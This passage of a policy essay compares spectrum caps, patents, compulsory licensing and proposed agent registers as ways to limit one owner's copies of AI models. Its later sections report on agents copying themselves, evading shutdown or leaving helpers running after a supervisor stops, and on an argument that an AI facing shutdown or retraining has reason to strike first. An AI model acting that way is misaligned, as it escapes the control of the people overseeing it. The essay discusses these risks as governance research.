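In 2014 the FCC tried a more limited protection in planning an "incentive auction", in which television stations would sell some of their channels and phone companies would buy them. These low frequencies travel far and pass through walls, and AT&T and Verizon already held much of the low-band spectrum available to phone companies. The FCC (2014) therefore set aside up to 30 MHz in each area for bidders without large low-band holdings.

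When the auction ended in 2017, T-Mobile had spent about $8 billion and Dish, a satellite television company that wanted to enter the mobile market, had spent $6.2 billion. AT&T spent less than $1 billion and Verizon spent nothing. Newcomers and smaller rivals did well, though how much the reserve contributed is uncertain. AT&T and Verizon might not have bought much even without the reserve, since they needed low frequencies less than the others did.

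Dish, now part of EchoStar, had a chance to become the fourth national operator. In 2020 it took over Boost Mobile, which T-Mobile had to sell when it merged with Sprint, and promised the government to build a national network. Its customer base then fell from 9.4 million in 2020 to about 7 million at the end of 2024, or 1.2% of the country's mobile connections. In May 2025 only 1.3 million customers were using its own network, while the rest used capacity rented from AT&T and T-Mobile.

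FCC licences come with build-out duties, which require the holder to serve a certain share of the population by a deadline. These duties are meant to stop companies from hoarding spectrum, and the FCC has sometimes enforced them against incumbents. When cellular operators had left parts of their areas uncovered after five years, the FCC (1996) offered those parts to others. The licences weren't worth much, and in January 1997 the FCC sold 14 such licences for a total of $1.84 million.

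In EchoStar's case the duties worked against the newcomer. SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite network, complained that Dish "barely uses" some of its spectrum, and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to revoke the licences. Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) concludes that Carr essentially forced EchoStar to sell. In August 2025 EchoStar announced that AT&T would buy licences for $23 billion, including all of EchoStar's low-band licences from the television channels. SpaceX agreed to buy most of the rest.

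### How the FCC judged the sale

The FCC approved both sales on 12 May 2026. Its order on the first, *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), describes the screens that have replaced the cap. FCC staff look more closely at a deal if it would give one company about a third or more of the mobile spectrum in a market, currently 385 of 1,123 MHz. They apply a stricter review if the company would have a third of the low-band spectrum, or 68 of 204 MHz. But the order says these screens "are not a hard cap".

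AT&T passed the first threshold in only 10 markets, with less than 1% of the population. It passed the low-band threshold in 354 markets, with about 65% of the population, and would hold an average of 37% of the low-band spectrum there. The FCC still found little risk to competition, because T-Mobile and Verizon also had plenty of spectrum in those markets and at least one of them had good coverage almost everywhere.

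Rural operators and two consumer groups, Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute, objected that the country was losing a possible fourth network. The FCC replied that EchoStar had never been much of a competitor, and that EchoStar would now get better terms for using AT&T's network. It added that wireless service prices had fallen by 3.6% in the year to March 2026 while EchoStar was cutting back. One year of falling prices is weak evidence of what a fourth network would have done. But the FCC had a fair point about EchoStar, and even the two consumer groups thought AT&T was a better buyer than its two larger rivals.

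The review tests whether existing competitors can respond if AT&T raises its prices. Three large companies that already have customers and spectrum usually can. The test is less useful for a company that hasn't entered the market yet, because current market shares don't reflect its absence. A regulator applying the same test to AI could let three companies divide all copying permits among themselves, as long as each had enough to compete with the other two.

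The sale also showed that a company can exceed a cap once it expires. The 40 MHz limit from the 3.45 GHz auction lasted only four years, until 4 January 2026. AT&T had asked for an exemption in September 2025, but the limit expired before the FCC decided, so AT&T no longer needed one. It could then hold up to 100 MHz, the entire band, in some places.

EchoStar did not become a stronger competitor soon afterwards. Several of its subsidiaries, including the one that built its network, filed for bankruptcy on 30 June, according to the FCC (2026). A judge has since released Dish from its promise to build a national network, as Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment* reports. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) puts its unpaid contracts with tower companies at more than $9 billion.

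SpaceX may turn out to be a stronger entrant than EchoStar was. The FCC (2026) approved SpaceX's purchase of about 65 MHz for a service that connects phones directly to satellites. In October the company agreed to pay $8 billion for low-band licences that would help it reach phones indoors. Oberoi (2026), in *Starlink Mobile's latest move could spell trouble for the big three carriers*, notes that SpaceX still lacks much of the infrastructure for a national network and that nobody knows when one might open. If one does, build-out duties will have moved spectrum from a struggling newcomer to a rich one, as well as to an incumbent.

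### The next auction

The FCC currently lets companies buy spectrum first and reviews their holdings later. In July 2026 it adopted rules for selling another 160 MHz, next to the C-band. Consumer groups and small internet providers asked for a limit on how much one bidder could win. The FCC (2026) refused because the proponents had not identified a specific threat to competition and because it preferred to judge the auction's results. Even the Competitive Carriers Association, which represents many smaller operators, opposed a limit, arguing that it could discourage bidders and reduce revenue without much benefit.

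Reviewing each purchase after the auction avoids blocking harmless ones. But by then the winner has made its plans, the government is expecting the money, and a refusal would mean holding another auction. Officials may find it much harder to refuse a licence at that point than to announce a limit beforehand.

Small businesses will get 15% or 25% off their bids, and rural operators 15%, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The FCC rejected a separate auction for rural operators. In the town example, a 25% discount would let a newcomer that could afford $3 million bid $4 million, still far below the incumbent's $7 million. Discounts of this size can make up for more expensive loans, but they can't stop a monopolist determined to keep others out.

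Build-out duties will be strict. Winners must offer service to 45% of the people in each area within two years of getting access to the spectrum, and to 80% within six years. The FCC expects many winners to build on their existing networks in the neighbouring band. An incumbent can add equipment to its towers, while a newcomer has to build or rent towers.

### Using these rules for copying permits

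Auctions and holdings caps would both carry over to copying permits fairly easily. A cap works best if the government announces it before the first sale, counts permits a company controls through others, and doesn't let it lapse just as the permits become valuable. It should also apply to resale, because the 2017 reserve kept low-band licences from AT&T for only nine years, until AT&T bought them from the company that had won them.

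Another method is to add supply, which helped mobile competition grow in the 1990s. The FCC let the two cellular operators in each area keep their spectrum, released more than twice as much as they had, and limited how much of the new spectrum they could buy. A government could do the same with copies. In the hypothetical market where one firm runs nine million of ten million instances, doubling the cap and selling the new permits only to others would reduce the firm's share to 45% without taking away any of its copies. Spectrum regulators must first clear old users out of a band, but a government can create copying permits at any time, if there are machines to run the copies.

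Use-or-lose rules would be harder to carry over to copying permits. The FCC can check whether a phone works in a town, but an AI company could keep its spare permits "in use" by running agents that did nothing worthwhile, so the government would have to check whether anyone was paying for their work. A newcomer would also need more time than an incumbent to find customers. If it didn't find them by the deadline, its permits would have to go back to a pool closed to large holders, or the incumbent would end up with them.

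Radio licences were divided among 734 local markets, so a small company could start in one city and grow. Copying permits for single cities wouldn't help newcomers in this way unless the law also restricted where clients lived, because a digital lawyer can work for clients anywhere.

The reason for limiting copies also differs from the reason for limiting broadcasts. Without licences, broadcasters would interfere with each other's signals, so even people who dislike regulation accept some rule about who may transmit. One more digital lawyer may lower the wages of the others, but it doesn't stop them from working. Apart from hardware shortages, only the law would make copying permits scarce, and the government would have to show that the benefit to latecomers was worth the higher prices.

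Limits on copying digital minds would also be harder to enforce than spectrum licences. Licence holders complain when an illegal transmitter interferes with the frequency they paid for, and engineers can trace the signal. An illegal copy on a private server interferes with nobody and gives off no signal to trace, which is one reason for proposals to limit computing power instead of counting copies.

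Spectrum licences also last a long time. Those in the next auction run for 15 years, and holders can renew them. A company that bought copying permits on those terms in 2027 would have them until 2042, through many generations of digital minds. Permits that lasted a year or two, with a new auction each time, would give latecomers regular chances to enter. But companies would invest less in training a mind if they might soon lose the right to run it.

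## Patents: exclusive rights that expire or must be licensed

Patents are an older answer to the same problem. A patent lets an inventor who publishes how an invention works stop others from using it for a fixed number of years, after which anyone may use it. From 1861 to 1994, American patents lasted 17 years from the day the government issued them. New ones generally last 20 years from the date of application.

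A law on digital minds could work the same way. The company that trained the first good digital surgeon would have the sole right to run copies of it for some years, and then have to let others run them. Governments have also ended patent monopolies early with compulsory licences, orders to let others use an invention free or at a set price. The two cases that economists have studied most closely involved an American telephone company and German chemical firms.

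### What Bell had to license

In 1956 AT&T controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment, and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, had invented the transistor. Together they made up the Bell System. The government had sued in 1949, alleging that Bell shut out other equipment makers by buying only from Western Electric and refusing to license its patents. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies.

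The case ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge signs without ruling on the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey later noted that the court had heard no testimony. Bell had to license all its existing patents for free to anyone who applied, except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had agreements to share patents with Bell. The decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents in force. Bell also had to license its later patents to everyone, but could charge reasonable royalties on them. It had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, but it kept Western Electric.

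An incumbent may be happy to share its technology if it can keep its customers. Bell itself had proposed the licensing. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department lobbied to keep the company whole and the Attorney General asked Bell for concessions that would cause it "no real injury". AT&T's shares rose sharply relative to the market in early 1954, during the settlement talks.

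Bell also appears to have delayed some pending patents in 1955 so that they would be granted after the cut-off date and earn royalties. An AI company facing a similar deadline could hold back its best model.

### Who used the free patents

A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so Watzinger and colleagues used citations to measure how much other companies built on Bell's inventions. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other companies, using patents from the same year and field that had received the same number of citations by 1949.

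Other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate until 1954. From 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming clear, they cited Bell's patents more. The average Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year, 17% more than the 0.115 expected from the comparison group. The difference disappeared around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample would have expired anyway.

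Young, small firms and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32%, and all others by 6%. Companies the decree left out did not cite them any more than before, so the free licences probably caused the increase. The size of the increase is less certain, since an earlier version of the research, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put it at 7%.

In telecommunications, which the lawsuit was about, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. Bell's telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by others, so rivals could use Bell's designs for free but had almost nobody to sell to. In other industries, Bell was not a competitor, and the decree kept it from becoming one. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, gave the case and Bell's liberal licensing some of the credit for the start of Silicon Valley. In the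 2020 published version, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

A newcomer with a free licence to the leading digital surgeon would be in the same position as those telephone makers if the incumbent also owned the hospitals, or the data centres where the copies had to run. The licence would be more useful in trades the incumbent had not entered.

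### German chemistry after the First World War

During and after the First World War, the United States confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from German and other enemy owners. Between 1919 and 1926, the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to 326 American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, sorted nearly 130,000 chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which contained at least one licensed patent. After the war, patenting by American inventors grew about 20% more in those 336 fields than in the others. Patenting by French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no such difference.

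American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. But Moser and Voena's tests suggest that firms tended to choose fields where they were weak, in which case the true effect could be larger than 20%.

The benefits came slowly, with the strongest effects in patents from after 1931, about a decade after the Foundation had granted most of the licences. One reason is that patents often leave out practical knowledge. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a German patent and failed. The German company BASF left critical details of its Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia out of its patent application, and American firms needed nearly ten years to reproduce the process.

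The file of a trained model contains everything a licensee needs to run it, so a newcomer with enough machines could start selling the work of copies the same day. But the file doesn't show how the owner trained the model. The chemical company Du Pont's later patenting rose about four times as much from licences it held itself as from licences held by other firms, which fits the idea that companies learn by making things. An AI company that could run a rival's model but not retrain it might learn much less. To help newcomers build something better, a duty to license would probably have to cover training methods as well as the finished model.

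### Would anyone still pay for the training?

World trade rules generally allow a government to issue a compulsory licence once talks about a voluntary one have failed, and in an emergency it can skip the talks. In 2007, when Brazil issued a compulsory licence for Merck's HIV drug, the company called it an "expropriation of intellectual property" and warned that it would hurt patients who needed new treatments. Critics fear that companies will spend less on research if governments can hand the results to competitors.

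Neither historical case shows such a decline. Bell built on its own patents a little less after 1955, but other companies' gains were larger, and Bell Laboratories' staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the American licences were associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany.

This evidence is less reassuring than it looks. Regulators set the return Bell could earn on its investments, which gave it little reason to cut research. Both orders also applied mainly to inventions that already existed. Under a permanent rule, by contrast, a company would know before training a digital mind that it would have to share the result.

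Having to license their patents may discourage smaller companies more than large ones. *Patent Rights, Innovation and Firm Exit* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) used the random assignment of judges at an American appeals court to estimate how owners respond when the court strikes down their patents. Losing a patent cut the owner's later patenting by an average of 50% over five years. The effect was large for small and medium-sized firms, especially those with many large competitors, but there was no significant effect for large firms. An owner who has to grant licences at a set price loses less than one whose patent is struck down, but the result is a good reason to exempt small companies. Otherwise, an incumbent with a million machines could license a newcomer's only successful model and sell far more copies of it than the newcomer could.

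Strong patents can also keep newcomers out, especially when many patents cover one product, a situation economists call a patent thicket. If a digital surgeon used 20 patented methods and each owner asked for 3% of sales, royalties would total 60% of sales. Large companies can avoid this by trading licences with one another, as General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse did with Bell, but a newcomer has little to trade. Owners may not even use the patents they hold. Watzinger and colleagues cite a 1934 official investigation that found Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225.

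### How long exclusive copying could last

The cost example gives a rough idea of how long a company would need to recover the $100 million it spent on training. Each copy earns $5,000 a year more than it costs to run, so recovering the money takes about a week with a million copies and two years with 10,000.

The exclusive period also has to end before the model is obsolete. Suppose the owner keeps improving its digital workers by 5% a month, the rate in the example of Shulman's copy groups, and the newcomer receives the version that existed when the period began.

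| Exclusive period | Owner's earnings with 1,000,000 copies | Owner's earnings with 10,000 copies | Output of the owner's newest copy, compared with a licensed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $2.5 billion | $25 million | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | $5 billion | $50 million | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | $10 billion | $100 million | 3.2 times |
| 5 years | $25 billion | $250 million | 19 times |

(Earnings are before the cost of training.)

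A two-year exclusive period would barely repay the small company's investment. The large company would earn a hundred times its training cost, then license a model that did less than a third of the work of its newest one. Rights that expired after 17 or 20 years would be useless to latecomers.

The law could end the exclusive period once the owner had earned some multiple of its training cost, instead of on a fixed date. The multiple would have to be well above one, because investors also pay for projects that fail. With a multiple of ten, the large company's right would end after about ten weeks and the small company's after 20 years. The owner would have a reason to exaggerate its costs and hide its earnings, so the government would need good auditors.

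Shulman worried that unlicensed copying would destroy the return on training. A compulsory licence could preserve a return by requiring licensees to pay a royalty. In the cost example, if newcomers paid an incumbent with a million copies a royalty of $100 per copy each year, their cost would match the incumbent's, and a million licensed copies would bring the incumbent another $100 million a year. But a royalty of $5,000 would take a newcomer's entire margin. Somebody would have to set the royalty, and the incumbent would lobby for a high one.

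The law would also need to set the terms before the first mind went on sale. The government's case against Bell took seven years, and a digital mind would be long out of date by the end of such a case.

### Dangerous models and unwilling minds

A patented invention is already public, so licensing it creates no risk of theft, but a trained model is a file that could be stolen from any company that receives it. If 50 licensees each had a 2% chance of losing the file in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 64%. If the stolen model could help someone make a weapon, nobody could take that ability back from the people who had the file.

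An independent data centre could reduce the danger by running the licensed copies for newcomers without giving them the file. The newcomers could sell the copies' work, but they would find it harder to study or retrain the model, and they would depend on the data centre's operator. For the most dangerous models, a government might reasonably refuse to require licences. The owners of those models would then keep their exclusive rights for longer than anyone else, which would give owners an incentive to exaggerate how dangerous their models were.

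Licensing emulations raises a further problem of consent that did not arise for the Chemical Foundation, which could license a dye to 326 firms. If emulations are people, licensing Emma's saved state to 326 firms would create versions of her working for employers she never chose, some of whom might be cruel. Shulman expected "great" ethical and practical difficulties in using patents and copyright to control copies of emulations, and compulsory licensing would add to them.

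The law could require an emulation's consent to each licence. But a company could train the emulation to be devoted to it and refuse to work for anyone else, just as OpenMind trained Emma to dread copying herself. The company would then have a permanent monopoly, even though the law appeared to respect the emulation's wishes.

A better rule for emulations might be to license only the methods used to train them. A newcomer could apply these to its own volunteer if the methods didn't depend on peculiarities of the first mind. It would have to pay for a scan but would not need to copy an unwilling person. Consent is not an obstacle for AI agents that have no interests of their own.

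### What protects trained models now

AI companies can patent particular techniques, but they mostly protect their best models by keeping the weights secret. Trade-secret law punishes people who steal the weights but allows competitors to develop equally good models independently. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no expiry date and requires no disclosure that latecomers could learn from, so a company can keep its monopoly on copying a model for as long as it keeps the weights secure.

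Contracts add some protection, since customers agree to terms of service that limit how they may use a model's answers. These terms are hard to enforce against people who use false names or live abroad. It is uncertain whether copyright covers weights, because American copyright protects human authorship and an automated process sets the numbers in a trained model.

### Learning from a rival's answers

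A latecomer can get some of a model's abilities without having its file. In distillation, a company asks one model many questions and trains another on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but several American companies say that Chinese competitors have done it to theirs.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic complained that the companies had broken its terms of service and its rules on which regions may use Claude. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, no more than a busy customer might have. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28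 million responses. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) says that campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, which would mean an average of over 600,000 responses a day.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency took up the complaint, accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The six were StepFun, Z.AI and the four that Anthropic had already accused. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as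 a whole.

It is just as hard to tell how much one model derives from another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly came close to the leading American systems although the company had comparatively little computing power (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). In July, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that nobody had shown evidence for this, and some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

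A lineage cap would make this argument much more important. If a distilled model belonged to the lineage of the model it learned from, every copy of Kimi K3 might use up a place that Anthropic wanted for Claude. If it counted as a new lineage, an incumbent could avoid the cap by distilling its own model. A regulator would have to decide whether one model descends from another, which experts still dispute.

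Opinions about distillation tend to follow commercial interest. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, describing the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Beijing has made a similar accusation against American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

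Distillation seems to save latecomers time. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result.

In April, Kratsios warned that distillation could also strip out guardrails and produce models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The guardrails he mentioned were meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", but a company could also leave out guardrails that stop a model from helping with weapons.

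An article in Just Security argues that technical defences have not been enough to stop distillation and that the United States should respond with trade restrictions and sanctions. Uren doubts that the United States can stop it. A rule modelled on patents would be a compromise. A company could forbid others to distil a new model for, say, a year, and would then have to sell them access for that purpose at its ordinary price. Latecomers could catch up lawfully, and the company would be paid for its model's answers. But the rule would still need enforcement abroad, because the companies now accused of distillation can apparently get those answers sooner by using false accounts.

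### Models that anyone can download

Some developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, have published the weights of major models, which works much like a free licence for everyone. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones, so a latecomer can already start from a fairly recent model without paying for its training.

Open weights also limit what an incumbent can charge. If its workers improve by 5% a month and the best open model is six months behind, each of its copies does 34% more work than an open one. If hardware costs $10,000 a year per copy, a newcomer can match the work of one incumbent copy for about $13,400 a year. The incumbent has to charge less than that, even if it has no closed rival.

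The newcomer still needs machines and customers, as the telephone makers did in 1956. It also depends on other companies continuing to release their models' weights. A patent expires regardless of its owner's wishes, but a developer can stop releasing weights at any time, and it will have more reason to stop once it has caught up with the leaders.

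## AI agents: registering copies and limiting their number

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot know how many copies exist or who runs them. A company that keeps its model closed can also lose count if its agents can start other agents. In 2026 lawyers and safety researchers proposed detailed rules for such copies, mainly to keep agents under control and to identify who should answer for the harm they do. Hardly any of these rules would stop one owner from lawfully running nearly all the agents in a market.

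### A register of every copy

The most detailed proposal, published in November, is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Every agent that does anything of consequence would have an entry in a register, tied to a person or organisation. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, compare AULA to the registers of companies, ships and cars, which identify who is responsible for an accident, though they do not prevent every one. Each registered agent would also have a contract, written partly in legal language and partly in code, setting out what it may do. Software would check each act against the contract beforehand and could allow it, refuse it, pass it to a central service for a decision, or refer it to the human in charge.

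Copying would go through the same check. The contract would state whether an agent may copy itself, for what purpose, how many times, and on which models and machines. Each copy would get its own entry under its parent's when it was created, and the contract would forbid unregistered copying. No copy could have wider powers than its parent's contract allowed, and each would shut down when its task was done.

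The contract would also limit the number of generations of copies. If every agent may create ten others, one agent can have ten descendants after one generation and 1,110 after three.

Some limits, including a spending ceiling, would apply to an agent and all its copies together. If each copy had its own ceiling, total spending could grow with every new copy. At $10,000 of hardware a year per copy, a shared ceiling of $10,000 a day would pay for 365 copies. Copies could also swamp the human in charge with questions, so the contract would limit the total rate at which they could refer them. Above that rate, the software would reduce the copies' powers or stop further copying until the human caught up. An agent could not approve requests from its own copies.

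The contract could make the responsible person liable for whatever the copies did, including any the agent made without permission. But a contract binds only the parties to it. Blycha and colleagues leave harm to outsiders to the ordinary courts. They call the interaction between the contract and the courts the most significant legal question their scheme leaves open.

The law would set minimum requirements for each class of agent, and the owner would decide the rest, including the number of copies. The incumbent in the cost example could keep its million copies if it registered them all. AULA is therefore an accountability scheme whose numerical limits protect owners from their own agents.

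### Copies outside the register

AULA would penalize unregistered agents mainly by excluding them from business. Banks, airlines and other businesses would refuse to deal with an agent that could not prove its registration, much as a bank turns away a customer who won't identify himself. The more businesses joined, the harder it would be for an unregistered agent to buy computing power or sell its work.

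Blycha and colleagues admit that their scheme would not stop anyone from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside it. The scheme would only reduce what such a copy could get from registered businesses. They consider special hardware to enforce the rules on robots and other devices, but this would not bind software that its operator moved elsewhere.

A dishonest employer could also hide copies behind a registered agent. Hanson's John Smith, who secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, could keep them on his own computers and sell their work through a single registered agent, and his customers would see nothing wrong. Blycha and colleagues list acts that involve no registered counterparty among the weaknesses they have yet to analyse. An inspector might notice that the agent was selling far more work than it could have done, but only if somebody compared its sales with its computing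 power.

There is little evidence yet of how well the scheme would work. A supercomputer simulation is comparing the harm that agents do with and without AULA, but Blycha and colleagues have not published its results. They expect the benefit to grow with the share of agents in the register, so protection would be weakest in the early years, when lock-in might develop.

### Caps that operators set for themselves

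*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, relies on simpler limits. One problem it discusses is a supervising agent that starts several helpers and is then shut down, while the helpers keep working unnoticed. It suggests that shutting down a supervisor should automatically shut down its helpers, and that every agent should have a time limit. As a backstop, the organisation that deploys the agents would cap how many helpers run at once and how much computing they use.

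AI agents on the open internet might copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. An operator can limit the damage by capping the number of agents and their total spending. If each copy costs $10,000 a year, for example, a total limit of $1,000 would keep ten forgotten copies running for less than four days. The operator could also choose a model that isn't capable enough to escape.

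These caps are sensible precautions, but an operator would set them to serve its own interests. In the example of Shulman's copy groups, the single owner also caps its copies, choosing 500,000 because that number brings in the most profit.

### Who would notice one owner taking over?

Reid and colleagues treat concentration as a risk. They cite experiments in which more capable agents negotiated better deals with other agents. Such agents could earn more money, buy more computing power and become more capable still. A good reputation could also keep growing, because well-known agents would attract more business and collect more reviews. Taxes, ceilings or redistribution might correct this, but the framework doesn't recommend any policies or say who would impose them.

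Somebody would first have to detect the problem. When several organisations share a platform, its operator can map which agents influence which others. The open internet has no such operator, and Reid and colleagues list monitoring for concentrated power there as an unsolved problem. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but nobody issues them to agents that people run on their own machines.

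Ownership can be hard to see even on a single platform. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only around 17,000 people behind them, an average of about 88 agents per person. A holdings cap that counted accounts instead of owners would miss this concentration.

A register like AULA's could supply the missing count, since every copy would have an entry tied to a legal person. But the public part of the register would leave out names, so a competition authority would need a legal right to see them. The register would also group copies under the agent that created them. If two banks each bought the same model and copied it, the register would show two unrelated groups. Enforcing a lineage cap would therefore require each entry to state which model the copy ran on and where that model came from.

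### Rules against unauthorised copying

Some AI agents can copy models to other machines under simplified test conditions, and success rates have risen quickly, according to recent evaluations reported in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) and Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

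Two non-binding statements in 2024 addressed AI systems that copy themselves. In March, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In May, more than two dozen governments at a summit in Seoul named replication without human approval as one way an AI model might evade oversight.

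European law treats self-copying as a risk that developers must assess. A recital of the EU's AI Act, which explains the law but creates no duty of its own, mentions models that make copies of themselves. The 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, includes self-replication among the capabilities that developers of the most advanced models should consider. It also covers security against a model that tries to steal its own weights. A developer that found such a risk would have to reduce it but could still run as many copies as it chose.

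OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework*, from April 2025, made autonomous replication a research category, meaning a possible source of severe harm that did not yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy noted only in parentheses that autonomous replication might warrant attention, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Company policies can change quickly, and Anthropic had issued six more versions of this one by May 2026 (Anthropic 2023). In China, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory count self-replication among seven major risks of advanced AI. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, define it as a model deploying a working replica of itself on other machines "without human supervision".

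Nearly all of these rules forbid only copying that no human has approved, so they would allow a chief executive to order a million copies. Those approved copies may matter far more to latecomers than a handful of escaped ones.

No law appears to limit how many authorised agents one owner may run. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of certain high-risk systems, but as Blycha and colleagues point out, it records the system and its provider and leaves out most agents. Competition authorities in America and Europe can block mergers and punish a dominant firm for unfair tactics. But they generally can't act against a company just for growing by selling more of its own product, which includes copying an agent to serve more customers.

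### Could an agent hold the right to copy itself?

The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies, and would make owners or users responsible for the harm the systems cause. An agent that isn't a legal person can't own a copying permit or the machine it runs on, so the right to copy stays with a human or an organisation. These laws don't limit how much of that right one owner may hold.

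An AI system may be able to get around a simple denial of personhood by controlling a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that someone could set up an American company whose operating agreement requires it to follow an AI system's decisions. The company would be the legal person and own the computers, while the AI decided how to use them. Ohio's ban on AI managers is aimed at such arrangements. The register proposed by Blycha and colleagues would also exclude them, because it would not accept an agent set up to act on its own behalf. If an agent's owner died, or was a company that dissolved, the agent would lose its authority when its credentials expired or it missed a required check-in. But Blycha and colleagues say the same register could attach obligations directly to AI systems if the law came to recognise them as persons.

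In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that future AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their argument is about human safety and does not depend on whether the systems are conscious. If humans can switch off or retrain an AI system whenever they like, the system has a reason to strike first, and humans who expect this have a reason to act before it does.

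Some invented scores show how trade could help. Suppose each side gets 10 points if both stay peaceful and 5 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 15 and the other gets nothing. Attacking then scores higher whatever the other side does. But if peace also lets both sides expect future trade worth 10 points to each, peace is worth 20, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein think such trade depends on contract and property rights, because an AI system that can't own anything or enforce a promise has little reason to keep its side of a bargain.

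The argument is weaker if one side expects an attack, because attacking still gets that side 5 points instead of none. Rights therefore help only if each side trusts the other to keep the peace. The argument weakens further if AI systems become so capable that human work is worth almost nothing to them. Opponents of the state bans argue, more modestly, that it may be too early to rule out trade that would benefit both sides.

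### Agents that pay for their own copies

Like Hanson's willing lawyer, an agent with property rights could rent a machine, start a copy and let the copy support itself. In Shulman's example of copy groups, hardware costs $10,000 a year and the first copies earn almost $50,000. If starting a new copy takes a month's hardware costs, about $830, the first agent could save enough in about eight days.

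A single owner would stop at 500,000 copies and a wage of $30,000 to protect its profit, but an agent that owned only itself would have no reason to stop there. Unless the agents shared values that led them to hold back, there would be about a million of them, each earning $10,000, as with free entry.

Property rights for agents could therefore break an AI company's monopoly over its own model, but the company might restore it through the terms on which it released them. If it charged every agent $20,000 a year to use the model, each agent would need $30,000 a year to cover its costs. Copying would again stop at 500,000, and the company would collect the same $10 billion as before. The agents would legally own themselves but would pay the company two-thirds of what they earned.

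Latecomers might do no better than under a single owner. If a million agents worked for the cost of their hardware, a rival with an equally good model could never earn back what it spent on training. A holdings cap would not help, since each agent would own only one copy, a millionth of the market. Only a lineage cap would limit them, but by then the agents might have a legal claim to reproduce.

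### What compliance costs a newcomer

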